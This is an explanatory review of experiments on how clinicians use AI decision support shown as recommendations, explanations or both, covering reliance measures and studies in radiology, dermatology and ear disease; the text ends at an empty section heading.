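# Recommendations, explanations or both: how clinicians use AI decision support as AI errors and task difficulty increase

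## What are the three presentation modes, and how is reliance on them measured?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient before they make a decision. Older systems follow rules that experts wrote by hand, such as a warning when two drugs interact. Many newer ones use a machine-learning model, which takes in an X-ray, blood results or a written history and returns an answer, such as a diagnosis, a risk class or a treatment. Below, "AI" means systems that use such a model.

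Clinicians normally have the final say, so an AI model's effect depends not only on its accuracy but also on whether they use its advice and catch its mistakes. The way its output is presented therefore matters a good deal. A recommendation-only display shows the AI's answer without reasons, perhaps with a confidence figure. A recommendation with explanation shows both the answer and the reasons. An explanation-only display shows reasons, evidence or findings and leaves the conclusion to the clinician. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians decide on written or recorded cases rather than on patients in their care.

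### One chest X-ray on three screens

A radiologist looks at the chest X-ray of a hypothetical 64-year-old smoker who has coughed for six weeks. The radiologist has to decide whether it shows a lung lesion, a spot of abnormal tissue that may be cancer and is often small and easy to overlook. In the experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists did this task with 50 real X-rays, 7 of which showed a lesion. The AI scored each image from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly none).

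The recommendation-only screen shows the radiologist the X-ray with a score of 11 beside it, but not which part of the image produced that score. The screen with an explanation shows the same X-ray and score, plus a coloured patch over the top of the right lung, where the pixels did most to lower the score.

The explanation-only screen has no number. It might show a short note beside the image, such as "rounded opacity, about 9 mm across, upper right lung, partly behind a rib." The radiologist decides whether that is a lesion. The model may well have computed its 11, but he never sees it.

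It is hard to show an explanation without also revealing the recommendation. If the radiologist got the coloured patch without the number, he could guess the number fairly well, because a single bright spot over one lung looks like a finding. A list of observations for and against a lesion reveals less. So knowing that an experiment used the explanation-only mode isn't enough to tell how much of the recommendation a clinician could infer.

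The coloured patch is a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. Some systems draw a box around the suspicious area instead. Feature weights do the same job for data in a table by listing how far each item, such as a blood value or the presence of bone metastases, pushed the prediction up or down. A system can also retrieve similar past cases whose diagnosis is already known. The search engine in *AI co-pilot* draws on scans from 621 patients with 69 lung diseases. A language model can also write out its reasoning in sentences, as in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Past cases suit an explanation-only screen well because they are meaningful on their own, whereas heatmaps and feature weights describe a prediction and are harder to interpret without it.

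### Recommendation, explanation and first judgement

Suppose the smoker's X-ray does contain a lesion at the top of the right lung. The AI's 11 is then right. But the heatmap might sit over the left collarbone, where there is nothing to see, and in that case the recommendation is right and the explanation is wrong. The reverse also happens. The note about a rounded 9 mm opacity can be perfectly accurate while the opacity is an old scar, so that the reasons are true of the patient and the conclusion drawn from them is false. Explanation correctness therefore needs its own check, apart from whether the recommendation is right. (An explanation can also be clinically true and still misdescribe what the model computed, which is a further problem.)

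The radiologist's first judgement, made before seeing the AI's output, can also be right or wrong. That makes eight combinations for a yes-or-no question, and they call for different behaviour. A radiologist who has missed the lesion should move towards the AI's 11 even if the heatmap is misplaced. One who has correctly recognised the scar should keep that judgement, however sensible the note sounds. An experimenter who varies only the recommendation and lets the quality of the explanations change with it cannot tell which of the two the clinicians responded to.

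### When the two answers match and when they differ

The clinician's first judgement and the AI's answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four situations. The doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) names them by whether the AI's answer is correct ("true" or "false") and whether it matches the clinician's ("confirmation" or "conflict"). In a false conflict, for example, the clinician is right and the AI is wrong.

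Rosenbacke concentrated on the errors. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) objected, in their *Reply to* Rosenbacke and two co-authors, that the errors can be understood only alongside the cases that ended well, and they published the full count. Their data come from an experiment in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that gave an answer and its reasons.

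| Situation | First judgement | AI's answer | Clinician keeps judgement | Clinician changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | right | right | 795, stays right | 58, becomes wrong |
| True conflict | wrong | right | 160, stays wrong | 199, becomes right |
| False conflict | right | wrong | 82, stays right | 64, becomes wrong |
| False confirmation | wrong | wrong | 131, stays wrong | 19, becomes right |

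False confirmation, where the AI agrees with a physician's wrong answer, is hard to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. To study it, Rosenbacke asked eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals to judge from risk-factor data whether each of ten children would have recurrent middle-ear infections. The physicians answered alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with feature weights added. Rosenbacke had set the AI to be wrong for four of the children. For those four, 24 of the physicians' 44 initial judgements were wrong and matched the AI's prediction, and the physicians changed none of the 24 after seeing it. "I don't change where I'm already correct", one of them explained. After the feature weights were added, only one physician went back to cases where their answer had matched the AI's.

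Rosenbacke attributes 29 of the 33 final errors on these children to false confirmation. That is too many by his own definition, because at least five of the 29 judgements were right at first and the bare prediction turned them wrong. The strict count is therefore at most 24, which is still a majority.

The 24 judgements were wrong before the AI came into it, so false confirmation does harm only if a matching answer makes clinicians less likely to correct the mistake, for example by ordering another test or asking a colleague. Rosenbacke's interviews fit this explanation, but he had no group that took a second look without the AI, so his data can't establish how many physicians would otherwise have corrected themselves. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners, wrong AI advice about skin lesions cut correct diagnoses by 24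 percentage points, yet the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. That average rise combines doctors whom the AI led astray with doctors whose mistakes it confirmed, so it supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of confirmation.

In the melanoma data, clinicians kept a wrong shared answer 87% of the time (131 of 150) and a right one 93% of the time (795 of 853). A match seems to make clinicians keep their answer more or less regardless of whether it is right.

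### Reliance as a proportion

The simplest measure of reliance, but also the least informative, is the agreement fraction, the share of a clinician's final decisions that match the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) both point out that a clinician who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the AI.

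The distortion can be considerable. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the experimenters set the AI's result to "abnormal" for eight chest X-rays without disease. Radiologists wrongly called 86.0% of them abnormal in one version of the display, but the figure was 51.4% without any AI. Well over half of the agreement with the wrong result would therefore have occurred without the AI, so the 86.0% figure alone overstates overreliance.

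It helps, then, to record a first judgement and look only at disagreements. The switch fraction does this, as the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician moves to the AI's answer. But it lumps good switches together with bad ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also uses two proportions that keep them apart:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, AI right, clinician switches}}{\text{all cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI right}}$$

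$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right at first, AI wrong, clinician stays}}{\text{all cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI wrong}}$$

Overreliance, following the AI when it is wrong, is one minus relative self-reliance. Underreliance, rejecting the AI when it is right, is one minus relative AI reliance. Reliance is appropriate when both relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance are high. No single number captures this, because a clinician who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance, and one who never switches scores 100% on relative self-reliance. If an experiment doesn't record a first judgement, overreliance can only be measured as the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians follow, and the eight X-rays show how much this can overstate the AI's influence.

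In the melanoma data, relative AI reliance was 55% (199 of 359) and relative self-reliance was 56% (82 of 146). Clinicians who disagreed with the AI therefore switched to its answer in 55% of cases when it was right and 44% when it was wrong, so they could tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but only slightly.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour and found the field's definitions fragmented. Participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, so reliance has mostly been measured in people who are not experts at the task.

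No rate of acceptance counts as normal, either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that acceptance is excessive:

- Users accept suggestions more often than the system is right.
- They accept wrong suggestions more readily than right ones.
- They accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right alone more readily than right suggestions when they would have been wrong.

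All of these measures compare acceptance with something else, because an acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the advice clinicians accepted was correct. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), 20 physicians used an AI's prediction and feature weights to help them predict whether immunotherapy would control a patient's lung cancer. They adopted 74.5% of the correct suggestions, but the lung-cancer experts among them also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones, and the non-experts 63.6%. The physicians' accuracy still rose from 57% to 65%, so an improvement in accuracy does not show that clinicians have learned to tell good advice from bad.

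### A worked example from ear images

Clinicians can accept AI advice at a similar overall rate but be much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 endoscope images of eardrums to three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents. For each image, the clinicians chose between chronic otitis media (here, a perforated eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. Three months later they reviewed the same images in a new order, this time with the AI's answer. The display was recommendation-only, with no confidence figure or heatmap. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

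Thirteen clinicians each assessed 100 images, for a total of 1,300 assessments. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases (79.2%), and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those final diagnoses were correct. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, which raised accuracy from 64% to 90%.

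These totals do not give the reliance proportions directly, and with a three-way choice, the clinician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. But each clinician saw the same five wrong recommendations, for a total of 65 encounters, which limits the remaining numbers to a narrow range. The AI was right in 443 to 448 of the disagreements, and clinicians switched to its correct diagnosis in 379 of them, so relative AI reliance was about 85%. In 41 to 46 encounters, the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Clinicians kept the right diagnosis in about 70% of these and abandoned it in 13, an overreliance of roughly 30%. False confirmation, in which the clinician and the AI made the same mistake, occurred 9 to 14 times.

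None of the three warning signs applies here. When clinicians had initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted about 85% of its right answers but only about 30% of its wrong ones. The oncology physicians were roughly as willing to take advice, but they accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

Low acceptance was no mark of good judgement either. The professors were the most reluctant group and accepted the AI's answer in 65.8% of disagreements, against 84.0% for the senior residents. Of the professors' 26 rejections, 11 ended in a correct diagnosis. With the AI they reached 89.7% accuracy, while the senior residents, who had started well behind them, reached 93.8%. In fact anyone who had simply copied the AI would have scored 95%. (The junior residents accepted 79.7%, and when they did reject the AI they were right only 8 times out of 48.)

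Not all of these changes in diagnosis reflect reliance on the AI. Of the 46 lost diagnoses, 33 had matched the AI's answer at the first reading, so following the AI cannot explain those changes. Yi and colleagues attribute them to ordinary variation between two readings three months apart. The same variation must have produced some of the 384 corrections, as must any learning between the readings, because every clinician read first without the AI and then with it. The images were also less ambiguous than those in clinical practice, because the researchers excluded any that two otologists had labelled differently. This probably removed hard cases and made both the AI and the clinicians look more accurate. The clinicians still seem to have improved with the AI, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

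### Error rates and difficulty

Overreliance was 30%, but only 13 diagnoses in 1,300 were lost because the AI was rarely wrong. The 30% describes how clinicians respond when they had been right and then see a wrong recommendation. How often they see one depends on the AI error rate, the share of cases in which the recommendation is wrong, which was 5% here. If the AI had erred on 40 images, as often as in Rosenbacke's experiment, and the clinicians had behaved the same way, the loss would have been about eight times as large. Their behaviour probably would have changed, since people who keep catching errors may start to look for them. An experiment with one planted mistake therefore cannot show how clinicians treat a system that is often wrong. Overall accuracy depends on their behaviour, the error rate and the mix of cases.

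Task difficulty here means how often comparable clinicians get a case wrong without AI, so it depends on both the case and the group of clinicians. Junior residents working alone got 46% of the ear images wrong, while professors got 21% wrong. The same images were easy for the AI. Predicting the response to immunotherapy was hard for both physicians and AI. Unaided physicians were right 57% of the time, and the model was only moderately good at separating patients who would respond from those who would not.

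Even within one set of cases, those that are hard for the AI may or may not be hard for clinicians. In the melanoma data, clinicians working alone were right on 70% of the readings where the AI was also right, but on only 49% of those where it was wrong. Their errors were clearly correlated with the AI's, although Wies and colleagues call the AI's and the clinicians' correctness independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis before seeing any advice. That procedure only ensures that the AI didn't influence the clinicians' readings. The ear images show no such correlation. Clinicians alone were right somewhere between 63% and 71% of the time on the five images that the AI got wrong, about the same as their 64% over the whole set, although five images are too few to support a firm conclusion.

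## Does adding an explanation to a recommendation improve clinicians' decisions?

An explanation can help clinicians by exposing the mistake behind a wrong recommendation or by persuading them to accept a correct one they doubted. It can also do harm by making a wrong recommendation more convincing or by giving clinicians grounds to reject a correct one. Experiments that compare a recommendation alone with a recommendation plus its explanation measure the net effect, which has varied between experiments.

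Two experiments published in 2026 reached opposite results. Radiologists were more accurate when a language model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave a diagnosis and little else. Primary care physicians assessing photographs of skin diseases gained most from a prediction alone and least from a written explanation. The evidence for both differences is weaker than it first appears, and both seem to come mainly from cases where the AI was right.

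### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of the 101 US radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases, taken from a series of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The experimenters randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups, so nobody saw more than one kind of display. An early-2024 version of GPT-4, a language model that accepts images as well as text, generated the advice, and the experimenters left its mistakes in.

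One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with four days of pain in her right eye, which had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had melanoma of the eye. The first group with AI read three sentences that concluded she had metastatic cancer, probably from the eye. The second group read a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a sentence or two for or against each. The third group read a step-by-step argument that the long blindness suggests an old disease of the eye, the masses elsewhere show that it has spread, and together these findings point to melanoma of the eye.

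| Display | Radiologists | AI's diagnosis right | Accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 15 of 20 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 13 of 20 in first place, 16 of 20 among the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Only the interval for step-by-step reasoning excludes zero. The relevant comparison here is between step-by-step reasoning and the bare diagnosis, and it favours the reasoning by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). If the format made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

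That result has several weaknesses. One is that the "bare" diagnosis usually came with some reasons, so the experiment mostly compares short explanations with long ones. The text of the "bare" version averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version, and often included a brief rationale or a paraphrase of the case. In the eye case, for example, it cited the masses in the liver as evidence of spread.

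The AI was also right on one more case in the step-by-step group, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed some of its answers. In a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, Spitzer and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. In a stricter check, they kept only the cases on which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% with no AI, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. But the percentages are consistent with only eight cases, and such high scores suggest that the AI was right on all of them. If so, the check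 leaves out the cases where an explanation might have helped a radiologist catch an AI error.

The experiment also did not measure how good each radiologist was without AI. With 23 people in one group and 24 in the other, a few strong readers in the step-by-step group could account for much of the 7.2-point lead. After adjusting for experience, computer skills and similar traits, Spitzer and colleagues report a lead of 7.0 points, which is no longer significant (P = 0.081). The same passage also gives these figures for the comparison with no AI, so one of the two labels is probably wrong and the adjusted lead is unclear. Adjusting for reading time and text length reduced the lead to 2.5 points, but that adjustment is too severe because longer texts and longer reading times are part of step-by-step reasoning.

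### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning worked because it let radiologists judge whether the advice was sound, and so follow good advice and override bad. Their figures support this only in comparison with the differential diagnosis. Compared with the bare diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning made radiologists no better at rejecting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning gave its answer 30.4% of the time. Radiologists with the bare diagnosis gave it 25.0% of the time if the brief rationale was correct and 30.6% if it was not.

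The two groups did differ when the AI's advice was right. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the AI's correct answer in 340 of 460 assessments (73.9%), compared with 320 of 480 (66.7%) for those who saw only the diagnosis. These are the only counts that fit the published percentages and group sizes. The 7.2-point gap is as large as the whole advantage of step-by-step reasoning. More than half of it would have arisen even if both groups had accepted correct advice equally often, because the AI made one more correct diagnosis in the step-by-step group. The rest reflects a somewhat higher acceptance rate, about 92% against 89%.

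The same counts imply that in eight of the 16 cases that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly step by step, its reasoning contained an error. Radiologists accepted the diagnosis in 94.0% of those assessments and in 90.8% of those where the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps closely, flawed reasoning should have put some of them off. It may be that they recognised the right diagnosis when they saw it and paid little attention to the argument, or that a long argument reassured them whatever its quality. (These are agreement fractions, so they overstate reliance.)

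The differential diagnosis did worse, although it also contained reasons and listed the right answer in 16 of the 20 cases. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that entry as their own diagnosis 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it was not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. That could explain why radiologists missed a disease that the list left out, but not why they so often kept to its first entry. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on what kind it is, since results with the two kinds, both from the same model, differed by 9.7 points, a larger gap than the one between step-by-step reasoning and the bare diagnosis.

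Spitzer and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on case difficulty. They divided the cases into the ten that the group without AI found easier and the ten it found harder. In both sets, step-by-step reasoning similarly tended to outperform no AI and the differential diagnosis. This suggests that the AI helped with harder cases as well as easier ones, but it doesn't show whether step-by-step reasoning has a larger advantage over a bare diagnosis when a case is hard. The pattern was also similar among general radiologists and specialists, though for general radiologists the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis was just short of significant (P = 0.0504). Specialists working on cases from their own field gained 13.0 points over no AI with step-by-step reasoning and 7.9 with the bare diagnosis.

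Even the best group was less accurate than GPT-4 working alone. The radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting GPT-4's correct answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones, so a display could have raised their scores just by making them agree with it more often. With a less accurate AI, agreeing more often could have lowered their scores.

### Primary care physicians and skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026) tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. Each physician viewed 12 photographs of skin and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. They were not told the patient's age or history. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually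 clears by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The experimenters chose the images so that the AI would be right on about 79% of them.

All the physicians saw the AI's prediction, in one of four displays. The first (recommendation-only) showed the prediction with a confidence figure. The second added a heatmap, and the third added three similar images with the predicted diagnosis. The fourth included an explanation in short bullet points, written by a version of GPT-4 that had no part in the diagnosis. The experimenters gave GPT-4 the photograph and the prediction, whether right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis.

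A separate experiment tested the same four displays on 623 laypeople, who had the simpler task of telling melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The table shows the change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

| Display | Physicians, first diagnosis right | Physicians, right diagnosis among their three | Laypeople, all images | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong |
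|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

All four displays helped the physicians a great deal. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was right 16.1% of the time. The differences between the displays are much less certain. The written explanation scored 8.1 points lower than the bare prediction, but the interval runs from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher. The heatmap did best on the looser measure of whether any of the three diagnoses was right. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the experiment, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a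 model's prediction". That describes the averages for the first diagnosis, but the data don't establish that a bare prediction is better.

The physicians also made little use of the AI. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right on 79% of the images. The right diagnosis was among their three in about 60% of cases, so they often noted the AI's suggestion without putting it first. Underreliance was a much larger problem than overreliance. On images where the AI was right, accuracy was 10.0 points lower with the written explanation than with the prediction alone. On images where the AI was wrong, it was 2.8 points higher. Neither difference is significant, but together they suggest that the explanations made physicians less willing to accept correct advice.

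### Were the physicians resistant to the AI's errors?

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians resisted wrong advice is too strong. It rests on the finding that accuracy hardly changed on the images where the AI was wrong, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who first mistakes Lyme disease for eczema, then adopts the AI's wrong prediction of pityriasis rosea, has followed a wrong recommendation, but the accuracy score stays at zero. Measuring how often this happened would require counting how many physicians changed their answer to the AI's wrong one.

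Laypeople started from 69.7% and so had much more room to decline, which makes the contrast between the groups hard to interpret. To get a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if their final answers were right only on images where the AI was also right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But someone who ignores the AI and happens not to know the answers to the two or three images it got wrong also counts as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge, and students presumably know less dermatology. The same problem affects the finding that deferential physicians had done worse without AI.

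The written explanations may also have helped physicians judge when their diagnoses were likely to be right. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Xu and colleagues found that this benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or refer the patient, and that could matter more than a few points of accuracy on a first guess. The experimenters also asked the physicians whether they would refer each patient, and those answers would test this benefit more directly.

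For laypeople, the written explanation produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. It was the best overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Neither its extra gain nor its extra loss over the prediction alone was significant, but the difference between the two was (P = 0.035). When the AI was right, laypeople also gained more from written explanations that dermatologists had rated poor than from poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images. They seem to have responded more to the text's fluency than to its content. The improvement came almost entirely from recognising harmless moles, and laypeople's ability to spot melanomas, where a mistake is more dangerous, barely changed.

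### Showing the AI's answer before or after the clinician's

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. About half made a diagnosis alone and then saw the output. The rest saw it from the start and later reconsidered their answer with it hidden. After both rounds, the order made no clear difference to accuracy. Physicians who saw the AI first were 2.0 points less accurate (from 9.1 points less to 5.0 more), and the laypeople's results were almost identical.

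The order may still have affected how much people deferred. Showing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential laypeople by 8.4 points on average, but the increase was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the group with written explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu said that written explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19.0 points represents only three or four people. The preprint's abstract states that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. In the published abstract, which Stanford reproduces, Xu and colleagues write more cautiously that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency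 to stay close to the first answer one sees.

They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues lean toward showing the AI's suggestion first, citing earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all when they came after. If early advice has more influence, it will do more good when it is correct and more harm when it is wrong, so the better order depends on how often the AI errs.

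The order also limits the comparison of displays. Only the physicians who answered alone first have a true "before" score, so the gains in the table presumably come from about half of the sample. That would explain why the intervals are so wide.

### Why might the two experiments disagree?

Part of the disagreement may be chance. Step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than the bare diagnosis in radiology, while the written explanation did 8.1 points worse than the bare prediction in dermatology. These results are about 15 points apart, and a rough calculation from their intervals gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The difference is probably real, but it barely exceeds the margin of error, and picking out two experiments because they disagree makes it look more reliable than it is. An extra 8 points also means something different for physicians who start at 11.5%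 than for specialists working in their own field.

A difference in the AI's accuracy can't explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results. GPT-4 was right on 75% to 80% of the radiology cases in the two formats that gave a single diagnosis, and the dermatology model was right on about 79% of its images. Accuracy matters more when comparing displays within each experiment. All four dermatology displays showed predictions from the same model, so that comparison is cleaner than the one in radiology, where the format changed some of the diagnoses.

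The kind of explanation may better account for the different results. In radiology, the model wrote out reasoning that helped produce its diagnosis. In dermatology, one model made the prediction and another wrote a defence of it. Such a defence sounds much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it gives physicians little help in judging the prediction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may also have made the text sound too confident. But the radiologists rejected wrong advice no more often when they saw the longer reasoning than when they saw only the diagnosis, so reasoning from the diagnosing model isn't necessarily better at revealing errors.

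Clinicians' ability to check the reasons may also have mattered. A radiologist could compare each step about the woman's eye with the description and the scans. A primary care physician had only a photograph, and someone who rarely recognises these conditions will struggle to judge whether the features described in the text are present or point to the disease. If so, specialists should benefit from reasons that refer to visible features. The evidence is mixed. In dermatology, the written explanation helped physicians least, whether dermatologists had rated it good or poor, and in radiology, errors in the reasoning did not deter the readers. Neither result is what we would expect if clinicians had checked the reasons carefully.

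Two experiments on melanoma address this more directly because they gave clinicians explanations in terms dermatologists use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations closely matched the ones clinicians gave. Clinicians trusted the AI more and felt more confident than with a conventional system, but the slight rise in their accuracy was not significant. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), compared AI support with and without explanations in 76 dermatologists. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, by 2.8 points (P = 0.013).

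Each dermatologist used both displays, so differences in skill between groups can't explain this result, though they might in radiology. The result supports the idea that specialists can use reasons they can check against the image. However, the benefit was small, and among the 61 dermatologists who reported their experience with dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument), it was unrelated to that experience. If the benefit depended on the ability to check reasons, the more experienced dermatologists should have gained more, unless all of them were already skilled enough to do so.

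Adding more and more detail does not reliably help either. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians classify breast images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. The clinicians began without AI and then used four displays, with ten images for each:

- the AI's classification alone
- the classification with a probability for each of the three classes
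- the same information with the estimated location of the tumour
- the location again, now divided into areas of high and low confidence

The first two displays are both recommendation-only, because a probability is a form of confidence figure. Only the display with the tumour's location includes something like an explanation. The AI had reached 81% accuracy in testing, close to the accuracy in the two 2026 experiments. Rezaeian and colleagues found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. The clinicians' age, gender and experience made no difference to their performance.

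The experiment can't show which step helped or hurt, because all the clinicians saw the displays in the same order. By the fourth display, they had practised on 40 images and had time to tire or form an opinion of the AI. Randomising the order for each clinician would have balanced out these effects.

### Confidence, trust and perceived helpfulness

Clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to which display helps them. In the radiology experiment, the three groups with AI rated its advice about equally helpful, yet their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points. The primary care physicians' confidence rose by 3.5 points with written explanations and by 1.8 with the bare prediction, the reverse of the order for accuracy, although the difference in confidence was not significant. In the 2023 melanoma experiment, explanations clearly increased trust and confidence but not accuracy. A hospital that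 chose the display its doctors trusted most might therefore adopt explanations even if they didn't improve diagnosis.

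## What happens when clinicians see an explanation but no recommendation?

Errors in GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not deter radiologists from accepting its correct diagnoses, perhaps because the diagnosis was already on the screen. If the display shows only the explanation, clinicians can't accept a diagnosis without reading the reasoning. They have to use the reasons to reach their own conclusion, and may notice that one is false.

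Leaving the answer out should also reduce false confirmation, because a physician who is wrong won't be reassured by seeing a matching answer. But it removes correct answers too. In the radiology, skin disease and ear experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians who used it. Hiding its answer therefore helps only if the extra thinking improves decisions more than seeing the answer would.

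### Evidence for and against the clinician's own idea

The best-known proposal for support that explains without recommending is evaluative AI. Miller (2023) introduces it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster, though this is only a stated preference.

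Miller illustrates the method with a skin lesion that could have any of seven diagnoses:

1. The software narrows the list. It highlights three diagnoses as plausible: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage).
2. The clinician picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma.
3. The software lists the evidence on both sides. The lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support basal cell carcinoma. Its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it.
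4. The clinician can examine another diagnosis in the same way, or ask how the evidence separates any two of them.
5. The clinician decides, adding whatever the software doesn't know.

Evaluative AI gives evidence about every option, while an explanation of a hidden prediction gives evidence about only one, though both designs count as explanation-only. Suppose the model predicts melanoma but the clinician sees only the explanation. It lists the asymmetry, the itching and the colour change, whatever diagnosis the clinician has in mind. A clinician who suspects basal cell carcinoma gets no help testing that idea, and doesn't learn what evidence counts against melanoma either. In Miller's terms, this design is still Bluster, who merely "pauses before stating their opinion".

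Evidence against an idea matters most in Miller's argument. He cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. The study describes how good trainees think, but it doesn't show that software can make others think that way.

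Miller concedes that clinicians who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort than reading an answer. He recommends the method for decisions that are important, infrequent and not rushed. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), which reports a long-running clinical case study, likewise describes the extra effort as worthwhile when the stakes are high and the decision maker has time.

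### Do people learn more when the answer is missing?

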